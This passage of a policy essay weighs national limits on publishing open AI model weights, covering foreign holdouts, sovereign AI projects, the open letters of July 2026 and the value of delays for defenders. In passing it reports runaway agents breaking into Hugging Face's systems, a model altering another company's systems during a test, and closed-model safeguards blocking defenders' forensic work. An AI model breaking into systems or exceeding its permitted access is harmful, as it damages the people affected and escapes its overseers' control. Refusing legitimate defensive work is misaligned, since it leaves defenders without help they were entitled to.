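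Foreign developers may also rely on American models. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in July 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. If he is right, a foreign developer's chance of matching a US model depends partly on how well US companies protect their hosted services.

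The critics' case would be strongest if the limit itself made developers abroad more likely to publish. They might publish more eagerly to win the users that American competitors lost by having to hold back. In the example, the limit on six developers would achieve nothing if it raised each of the four remaining developers' chance of publishing from 10 to about 23 per cent, because the chance that at least one of them publishes would again be 65 per cent (1 − 0.77^4).

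Graylin and Rosenwasser think that the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic of 12 June 2026 prompted competitors abroad to react. The next day the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, with weights that anyone could download. Rio's model came out a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls. "None of this was coincidence," they write. But Z.ai cannot have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the order can have affected only the timing and marketing of its release. Rio used weights that Alibaba had already published, and the R Street Institute describes Fugu as a system that coordinates several models. The episode is good evidence that competitors will exploit an American restriction, but weak evidence that they will publish models they would otherwise have kept closed.

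### Whether restriction pushes use into less supervised places

Gomes adds that restrictions can make AI use more dangerous as well as move it elsewhere. Most countries lack the computing power to train frontier models, so people there depend on open weights or on services hosted abroad. If a government cuts off open weights and offers no supervised alternative, Gomes expects some users to turn to unauthorised tools, some to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and others to move to providers outside Western regulation. Activity would shift from places that somebody can at least partly audit to places with very little oversight. He expects less of this shift if governments combine restrictions with measures such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services.

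This mechanism is plausible, but Gomes's evidence for it is indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case proves that buyers evade controls on scarce hardware, but it is weak evidence of where people go when a developer withholds a model's weights. He also notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. These accumulated while US developers were free to publish, so restriction cannot explain the growth.

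A survey by the research firm Gartner is slightly more relevant because it concerns people ignoring a ban. Of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. But employers had imposed these bans, and the tools remained freely available to everyone else. None of the three examples compares behaviour before and after a limit on releasing weights.

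In his discussion of objections, Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and says only that displacement may offset the gain. The evidence is compatible with that claim, but it does not support the stronger one in his conclusion, that closing access on its own moves the security problem instead of solving it.

Many people in Italy evidently looked for a way around the country's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compares Italian behaviour after the ban with an estimate, based on other countries, of what would have happened without it. Google searches for VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, rose, as did the number of Italians reaching the encrypted Tor network through "bridges", entry points that are harder to block. Even so, *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that the productivity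 of software developers in Italy fell by 8.7 per cent immediately after the ban, and that this may be an underestimate because some of them still had access.

Displacement was therefore only partial, even though the ban was easy to get around. The case has limited bearing on model weights, because OpenAI was still running ChatGPT for the rest of the world and Italians could reach it by using a VPN to appear to be elsewhere. A VPN cannot help users download weights that nobody has published, so they would need a substitute from another developer.

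Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Nearly all of that growth must have come before the June order, the first US export restriction on a particular AI model, because they published the figures less than three weeks after it. American companies could still publish and sell their models freely until then, so low prices and good performance are a more likely explanation for the growth than export limits.

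The worry about lost oversight is more convincing for limits on hosted models than for limits on publication. Anthropic can no longer monitor customers who switch to a downloaded model. The June order, which took two of its models offline for 18 days according to the R Street Institute, may well have led some customers to do this. But someone who runs a Chinese open model because no American open model is available would have been unsupervised with either. In that case the United States mainly loses influence over the model itself, because it can require an American developer to test a model or add safeguards before release but cannot require this of Z.ai.

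Restriction also affects some users much more than others. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models how different groups obtain a substitute when a developer withholds a model. Commey notes that Gomes does not compare security outcomes for different groups. A state agency or well-funded criminal group may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through an intermediary. Commey treats these routes and foreign releases as independent chances that add up, so closing one still leaves a sophisticated attacker with the rest. Opportunistic attackers have few such routes and depend largely on public copies, so a national limit could stop many of them until a foreign developer published a comparable model.

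## The view that states should spread open weights rather than hold them back

Some people think a government should want powerful weights published, preferably by its own developers. This goes further than the claim that a national limit only moves release abroad, which someone can accept while still wishing that nobody would release such weights. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) writes that a country with a technological lead can either restrict access to the technology or spread it so widely that the rest of the world comes to rely on it, and recommends that the United States spread it.

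Countries that cannot train frontier models also tend to favour publication, because they hope that having their own copies will make them less dependent on foreign suppliers and able to leave them. Producing countries, by contrast, hope that users will come back for the next version and for the products sold around it.

### What a producing country hopes to gain

A developer that gives a model away earns nothing from the file. The benefits come later, if engineers get used to that family of models, companies fine-tune it for their products, and chip designers make sure their hardware runs it well. Switching to another family then means repeating some of this work. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* predicts that the country whose models become the building blocks of other people's AI will collect the commercial returns and have lasting influence over standards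 and security. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year before the article appeared in August 2026, though many of those downloads may never lead to a product. Developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Chinese companies make money from free models. Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud business. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, and the company's revenue from hosted access has reportedly tripled since the release. In August 2025 DeepSeek published a model in a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on their hardware on its release day.

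The Chinese government has its own reasons for supporting open weights. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for support for open-source AI and described the moment as a "rare, historic opportunity", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, attribute the policy mainly to China's shortage of computing power. Webster points out that Chinese start-ups have too few chips to serve many users while also training their next models. Publishing the weights helps because users can run the models on their own computers. Cheung and Wang add that open models give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise for, and that Beijing is exploiting the lack of US legal tools for regulating published weights.

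*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) also gives two other reasons, prestige and the wish to undercut American companies that charge for closed models. Popular models help Chinese diplomacy too. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 shortly before China inaugurated a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) suggests that Beijing's bid to lead AI governance would probably not get far without such models. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* (December 2025) describes government support as substantial but not the only reason for the success of Chinese open models, and says there is no guarantee that it will last.

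Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that the US government also sees "geostrategic value" in open-weight models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government argued that such models could become standards in business and research worldwide. It promised them a supportive environment but left each developer to decide whether to publish.

American policy has done more to sell complete AI systems than to spread weights. In April 2026 the Commerce Department opened applications for the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of US companies compete for federal support to sell packages of AI technology and infrastructure to foreign partners. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that the programme may fail unless it gives buyers the control they want. Saif Khan,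 a former official quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic to lead much of the world to prefer Chinese open weights, "at least on the margin".

In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) recommend stronger support for open models in the United States, incentives for companies to use permissive licences, and changes to export controls. Hedlin wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Safer American models would help ordinary users who would otherwise choose Chinese ones, but they would do little to stop attackers, who can pick whichever published model suits them best.

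It is hard to establish how much influence a country gains by spreading open weights. Sharma compares the strategy with China's earlier success in selling telecoms equipment. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit for a national network, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. Ethiopia later had to split a follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power. Removing equipment is also expensive. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to take Chinese gear out of rural US networks, but the approved costs reached $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished after six years.

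Model weights are much easier to replace than a telephone network. Sharma accepts that moving a Chinese model to US chips takes days, and that a ministry that could retrain on an American model within a few months is not yet dependent on China. The comparison is therefore mostly a forecast of what will happen if fine-tuned models, software and trained engineers accumulate around Chinese model families.

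One of Sharma's own examples suggests that older kinds of leverage still matter more than whose model a country uses. In 2025 Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI, DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, and retracted the announcement within a day under US pressure.

### What countries without frontier developers want

A government that uses a closed foreign model depends on the supplier's prices and decisions, and on the supplier's own government. The June order showed Anthropic's foreign customers how quickly they could lose access. A ministry that runs its own copy of an open model avoids this risk and does not have to pay to train a model from scratch.

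Governments have acted on these motives. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter article by a co-author of the CNAS Sovereign AI Index, counts 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China as of January 2026. Of these, 43 had released weights or announced that they would, and only three were clearly closed. Among the 43, 26 had released weights under permissive licences, 11 had released them with restrictions such as a ban on commercial use, and six had not yet made their announced release. A small pilot counts the same as a national flagship, so these figures are better evidence of what governments prefer than of how widely people use the models.

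Forty of the projects disclosed how they built their models. Seventeen trained from scratch, 19 started from another developer's open weights, and four did both. This choice determines how much independence the model gives a government.

| Country | Publicly backed model | Starting point | Outside developer it may need for a better base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Apertus | Trained from scratch | None |
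| United Arab Emirates | K2-Think | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM | Meta's Llama | Meta |
| Poland | PLLuM | Mistral's models, at least in part | Mistral |

Switzerland is the most independent of the four, but it must pay for any better model itself. The United Arab Emirates has hedged by planning to run on American hardware while building its flagship reasoning model on Chinese weights. The university MBZUAI and the technology company G42 released that model, K2-Think, in September 2025, a few months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a huge data-centre project with American partners.

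France has its own producer, Mistral, a private company with considerable political support. Governments in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have built on its models, which gives France a smaller version of the influence China and the United States want. But Consensus Drift finds no new Mistral-based government project announced in 2025 after Poland's in February. South Korea, like Japan, India and Germany, is training models from scratch and aiming at the frontier.

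American developers still had the strongest position in these official projects. Among the 36 disclosed uses of an existing base model, Meta's Llama accounted for 14, Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six, Qwen for five and OpenAI's Whisper, a speech-recognition model, for three. Only one of the Qwen projects dated from before 2025, and one more was added in each quarter of that year. China looks much stronger in the Hugging Face figures, which cover developers of all kinds. The index also predates the most capable Chinese releases of 2026.

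### What they would lose if publication stopped

If publication ended tomorrow, governments could keep using every model in the table. Sharma argues that they depend on "the next release they don't have". Their old models would gradually fall behind what competitors use, and a country that wanted to keep up would have to find another supplier.

This could happen to several suppliers at once. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the first version of its Muse Spark model was unsuitable for open release, after it crossed the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological capabilities before safeguards were applied. Consensus Drift also reports signs that Alibaba is becoming more closed. Meta has since announced that it will publish the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, but governments that built on Llama have learned that their supply depends on decisions they have no say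 in.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* interprets as a potential shift away from the country's long support for open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that if China stopped publishing open weights, foreign start-ups and research institutions would suffer even more than China's own AI industry. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts access to hosted models through an interface. Foreign users could therefore still use restricted Chinese models as a service, on much the same terms as closed American ones. But they could no longer run the newest models privately, study their internals or keep them if relations with Beijing deteriorated.

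A government in that position could switch to another open family, though it would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing. It could also pay for a closed service and give up some control, or train its own model, which costs far more. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* concludes that uncritical use of Chinese open models exchanges one dependency for another. The new dependency is milder, however, because the supplier of an open model can only withhold improvements, whereas the supplier of a closed one can end a customer's use immediately. This difference matters considerably to a hospital or tax office that needs to keep a service running.

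### The open letters of July 2026

The release of Kimi K3 led US officials to consider restricting Chinese open models, and two groups of companies wrote letters opposing broad restrictions. Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, summarises both. The Little Tech Association, which represents smaller firms, sent the first letter to the White House science office on 22 July with 179 signatories. The signatories accepted that China publishes weights as a competitive strategy, but concluded that the United States needs open models of its own and should keep access to foreign ones. They wanted safeguards to depend on a model's capabilities, who uses it and how they deploy it. They warned that a ban would be an "intelligence tax" on developers who had to buy more expensive models.

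Nvidia and Microsoft led the second letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, two days later. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that it began with 25 signatories and had 235 by 2 August. Despite the title, the signatories included foreign companies such as France's Mistral, Japan's Sakana AI and Germany's SAP and Siemens.

The letter's domestic case for publishing weights would hold even if China published none. Universities and small businesses can build on a strong model without training one, and customers can change suppliers without losing what they have built. Microsoft and the other signatories also see a security risk in relying on a few closed models, because each becomes a single point of failure. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They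 admit that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

When runaway OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that month, the company's security team first tried to use leading American closed models to analyse the attack. Huxiu reports that the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender's forensic work from an attack. The team turned to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. The incident is good evidence that crude safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence for publishing every capable model, since a developer could also give verified security teams a closed version with fewer restrictions.

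Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they hold. OpenAI fits this pattern imperfectly because it signed within days, though it was missing from the first list of signatories.

Anthropic did not sign the letter, but Dario Amodei agreed with much of it and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main doubt concerns biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise. If he is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model would favour the attackers. The mandatory tests he proposes would determine whether each model poses this danger, and Anthropic would exempt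 less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Anthropic has a commercial interest in burdens on open competitors, but a test that applied equally to its own models would be an unlikely way to pursue that interest.

### The exemption from the federal review

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished the framework for these reviews by its 1 August deadline but refused to disclose its contents. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who described a meeting between officials and AI companies on 4 August.

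By their account, only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities are to go through government testing, and American open-weight models are exempt. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report that draws on US media, adds that open models could face review later if their capabilities jump. Submission is voluntary, although some in the industry think releasing a model without submitting it would be risky. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the most likely to take part.

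The diffusion rule also exempted published weights, but the reasons for that exemption do not apply well to pre-release review. Export law does not restrict what anyone can already obtain, whereas a pre-release review happens while the developer still has the only copy. The government can then learn what the model can do and ask for changes, and it will not get another chance if the model is open.

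MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees that banning open models as a category would be "a terrible idea" but sees no reason to exempt them from testing. The best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a cybersecurity test, an outside contractor's mistake left it connected to the internet, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after it began selling the model. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, so the exemption would spare that version from review, even though publishing the weights makes any fault harder to correct.

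A reviewer can test the version of an open model that attackers would have by removing its safeguards first. If the result is dangerous, the developer can decide not to publish the model, or can retrain it without the dangerous knowledge. This answers the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards. MacCarthy instead replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, through distillation or fine-tuning. That reply is not very strong, because the developer of a closed model can watch its fine-tuning service and close accounts.

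The European Union has taken a different approach from the United States. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models recommends core safety measures before release, whether or not developers publish the weights. Because nobody can monitor an open model properly after release, the code advises developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards beforehand and on documentation for later users. Özcan and colleagues would go further and let developers publish advanced models only with credible evidence that they have dealt with the risks. A country could adopt that rule and still subsidise open models heavily.

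### Why these policies create holdouts

A government that benefits from publication has a reason to stay out of any agreement to restrict it. Suppose countries A and B can each publish a model with a dangerous capability. A country that publishes alone gains 10 units of business and influence, and if both publish, each gains 4. If either publishes, each country loses 6 units to misuse, because attackers need only one public copy. The numbers are invented, but the incentives do not depend on their exact size.

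| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −6, B: 4 |
| A publishes | A: 4, B: −6 | A: −2, B: −2 |

A does better by publishing, whatever B does, since it gets 4 instead of 0 if B withholds and −2 instead of −6 if B publishes. The same is true of B, so both publish, even though both would be better off if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

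If the harm from misuse is 12 for each country instead of 6, a country that publishes alone gets −2, which is worse than the 0 it gets when both withhold. An agreement to withhold can then work, but only if each country believes the other will keep to it. A country that expects the other to publish will publish too, because −8 is better than −12.

An agreement can hold without outside enforcement only if misuse would harm a country more than the country could gain by publishing weights while others hold back. A government that builds its foreign policy or its chip industry around open weights has more to gain from publishing, so fewer capabilities are dangerous enough to make restraint worthwhile. An agreement looks more promising for models that could help make biological weapons, because an epidemic could easily reach the country that published the model. Amodei thinks limited cooperation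 with China may be possible in this area for that reason. Agreement on cyberattacks is harder, since a government may expect its rivals to suffer most of the damage.

Countries that depend on other people's weights have a different reason to resist restrictions. They share the harm from misuse, but they also get a free model that they could not have made. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed the development of open-source AI for the public. Countries that depend on open weights would probably be more willing to accept a restriction if it came with reliable access to capable models on other terms. If the programmes to build models from scratch in South Korea, Japan, India and Germany succeed, more governments will have frontier weights of their own to publish, and any agreement will need their consent too.

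MacCarthy wants the United States to require safety testing of all models, open and closed, foreign and domestic, before they can enter its market. That would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to accept tests and give American negotiators something to offer Beijing. Washington gave up this leverage in advance when it exempted open models, and it would have trouble asking China to hold back weights that American companies are free to publish without review.

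## The view that a limited delay is worth having

Some people think a national limit can be worth having even though foreign developers will eventually publish comparable models, as long as defenders use the delay to prepare.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", a time when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still build defences. Toner favours limited delays but rejects the goal of preventing dangerous capabilities from ever spreading. A government whose policy is aimed at the frontier only has to watch the few developers with enormous computing clusters. But preventing terrorists from using AI means restricting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The cost of reproducing a given capability falls quickly once someone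 has achieved it, so a government that tried to restrict it forever would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers.

Toner compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute stresses that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that governments could enforce it only because weapons depend on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. These are good arguments against trying to control a capability permanently, but weak ones against delaying its spread by a few months.

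*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why there is a usable interval between large developers reaching a capability and others reaching it. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model to a given level. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More people can therefore afford any given capability over time, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same improvements also give the biggest spenders a better model for their money, which they call the performance effect. In their illustration, a large developer reaches "Capability X" first, then a medium-sized company, and finally an individual, by which time the large developer has moved well beyond it.

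Dangerous capabilities will usually appear first at a few large developers. Pilz and colleagues think that society's ability to protect itself depends on the "critical period" between the discovery of such a capability and its spread to malicious users. A developer that publishes the model's weights ends this period at once.

### What a delay is worth

The delay that a restriction causes is the difference between two dates:

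delay = date on which the first holdout publishes equal capability − date on which the restricted developer would have published

If the holdout would have published first, or if the restricted developer never intended to publish, the delay is zero.

The adaptation buffer, the time defenders have between a model's launch and the first public weights of similar capability, can be longer than the delay a restriction adds. Suppose a US company launches a closed model in January and plans to publish its weights in March, and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model in August. Defenders have two months without a restriction and seven months with one, so the restriction adds five months. Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones usually start from the closed model's launch, so they overstate what a restriction achieves if the developer would have waited before publishing. They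 overstate it even more for companies like Anthropic that do not publish the weights of their leading models.

The length of the delay also depends on the number of holdouts, because the delay ends when the first one publishes. If four foreign developers are each equally likely to match the model at any time in the next ten months, each takes five months on average. If their timing is independent, the first of the four takes two months on average (10 ÷ 5).

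The value of the delay is then:

net value = delay × harm avoided per month + value of defences completed in that time − benefits forgone

The first term covers attacks that would have happened during the delay. The second covers later attacks that fail because defenders finished something in time. The benefits forgone are those of having the weights, such as private use, fine-tuning and research. Customers can still get some of these benefits through a hosted version of the model.

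Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month of withholding a model prevents 2 units of harm and forgoes 3 units of benefit. Defenders are working on two projects. A programme to patch important software takes two months and is worth 5 units, and a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA takes six months and is worth 12. Each counts only if they finish it before a comparable model is public.

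| Delay | Harm avoided | Defences completed | Benefits forgone | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 months | 6 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 months | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 7 months | 14 | 17 | 21 | 10 |

The delays of three and seven months are realistic upper figures for late 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind the frontier overall, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts open models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

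In the example, a longer delay is not always better. Between the third and fifth months, the public keeps losing benefits while defenders finish nothing new, so a limit that ends shortly before the screening system is ready is worth less than one that ends two months earlier. The limit delays the US company that would have published in March by five months, and that delay is worth nothing here, even though the foreign model came seven months after the company launched its own.

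If defenders did nothing with the time, this limit would do 1 unit more harm than good each month. It would be worth having even then if withholding the model prevented 4 units of harm a month instead of 2. The case for a buffer therefore matters most for models whose release would do somewhat more good than harm in an ordinary month, because whether the limit is worth having then depends on what defenders accomplish.

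### How far ahead the withheld models are

A delay of a few months matters more when AI is improving quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

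If open models follow the same path a few months later, the withheld models' time horizons are longer by a factor of 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6). That factor is about 1.8 for a three-month lag and about 3.8 for a seven-month lag. The best public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours, so an open-weight model would reach about 15 hours with the shorter lag and 7 hours with the longer one.

These ratios are more reliable than the hours themselves. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for one model, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Systematic errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed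 by less than 10 per cent in every version. A change of that size would put the two ratios at 1.7 to 1.9 and 3.4 to 4.5, but uncertainty about the lag matters more.

However, a model with 3.8 times the time horizon is not 3.8 times as dangerous. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmarks can rank models but cannot measure how much better one is than another, because no scale of AI capability has equal steps. Time horizons have this problem too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated them for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

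The danger a model poses also depends on whether it is capable enough to carry out a particular attack. Suppose a cyberattack would take a skilled person 20 hours. A closed model with a 27-hour horizon could probably carry it out, while an open model with a 15-hour horizon would fail more often than not, so withholding the closed model would make a difference. If the attack took 5 hours, both models could do it, and withholding the closed model would not protect anyone from that attack.

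Even this comparison is too favourable to the defenders, because the horizon describes a single attempt. If each attempt has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, an attacker who can check the result and try again has about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding within five attempts. A weaker model may therefore be good enough for attacks that are easy to repeat, just as two security firms got good results by running older open models in parallel.

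The ratio is very weak evidence about biological weapons. METR's trend is based mostly on software tasks, and models do less well on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models could improve greatly on METR's tasks without becoming much more helpful in a laboratory, or the reverse.

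### Whether defenders use the time

A withheld model can be useful to defenders. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers could use their best models to find software flaws before weaker public models can exploit them. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos gave some organisations the chance to do this. Toner wants a much broader effort, including training for the operators of critical infrastructure and plans for recovering from a large cyberattack. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already called for more work on reducing the harm from capabilities that spread, because the spread becomes harder to control as the number of developers grows.

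*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a surge of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026. Lambert's best guess is that more people and resources are going into patching, and he takes reports of strained emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. This is reasonable evidence that defenders respond once they know about flaws, but weaker evidence that withholding models helped, because nobody knows how much patching defenders would have done if the models had been released.

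A patch also protects nobody until users install it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could use public security fixes for the Firefox browser to build attacks before the fixes reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who use a withheld model to find hundreds of flaws could therefore put users at risk if they publish fixes faster than they can distribute them. The delay model should count a defence from the day it reaches most users, which may be months after someone writes it.

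The record in biosecurity is less encouraging. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so. She suggested defences such as screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offered these as a sketch, since she is not a biosecurity expert.

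Her model for DNA screening was a set of rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, but Özcan and colleagues note that President Trump had already revoked that order in January 2025. The same three researchers still called for more rigorous screening in a later article for Transformer. A government can evidently have a clear warning and let much of the time pass. That weakens the case for an extra three months, although it also suggests that governments could gain a lot by acting sooner.

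A short delay helps some of these measures much more than others. A government can buy masks within months, and a software company can patch a product within weeks. But a universal flu vaccine would take years of research, and an extra seven months would rarely decide whether it was ready in time. Pilz and colleagues also doubt that a better model always helps the defence. Even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They think governments may have to restrict such capabilities early because there may be no adequate defence to prepare. In that case, the only benefit of the delay is any attacks it prevents while it lasts.

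Toner herself says the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive together. One remedy is better forecasting. If tests show in November that models will have a dangerous capability by January, defenders gain two months without any developer having to withhold anything.

### Whether foreign developers speed up or slow down

A restriction could shorten the delay it creates if it prompted foreign developers to release competing models sooner. In the example above, a foreign release two months earlier would cut a three-month delay to one month and reduce its net value from 2 to −1. It would cut a seven-month delay to five months and reduce its net value from 10 to 0.

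A foreign developer that already has a comparable model can publish it almost immediately, as Z.ai may have done with GLM-5.2 after the June order to Anthropic. One that still has to train its model cannot speed up so easily. The risk of a rapid response is therefore greatest when the lag is already short, and there is little delay left to lose.

The delay gained by withholding a model can be short. In 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of its open model gpt-oss for more safety testing. According to Transformer, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability within weeks of its eventual release, without presenting comparable evaluations. They were probably close to finishing these models anyway, so a rule that kept gpt-oss closed would have delayed public access to its capabilities by only a few weeks. It is unclear from this episode whether the two Chinese companies hurried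 because of OpenAI.

Withholding weights could also slow foreign developers down, because a competitor that has the weights can build on the model and use it to generate training data without anyone noticing. Without them, it has to do more of the work itself. In the example, one extra month would let defenders finish the screening system, raising the value of the delay from nothing at five months to 11 at six months.

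Companies behave as if their secrets were worth copying. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason to keep such information private, and the redactions concerned its research rather than model weights, but they are still some evidence that copying saves competitors time.

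Hosted access shortens the delay, because foreign developers can distil a model without having its weights, as Moonshot allegedly did with Anthropic's Fable. A law that restricts only the publication of weights therefore probably slows capable foreign developers much less than it slows a small company that depends on free weights.

### Why delaying training is different

Anthropic has tried another kind of delay. In November 2026 its chief executive announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the main purpose was to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended.

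The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is so small because Anthropic has not stopped its research. During the six weeks, its staff and existing models can keep improving the training methods for the next run.

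The group expects more from a waiting period before each new model can be used to develop the next one. If Anthropic kept its experimental 14-day wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposes for the whole industry would delay it by about two months. That estimate generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Both estimates are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

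None of these estimates measures the effect of restricting release. Unlike a training delay, which postpones the capability itself, a release restriction postpones when the public can download a model that already exists. If a law stops a developer from publishing a finished model and no holdout matches it for three months, the public waits the full three months, no matter how much research the company does in the meantime.

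Release restrictions and training delays also differ in what defenders can do in the meantime. Under a release restriction, the developer can let security teams use the finished model to look for flaws while attackers have no copy. During a training delay, nobody has the new model, but defenders still gain time for work that does not need it, such as improving hospital networks.

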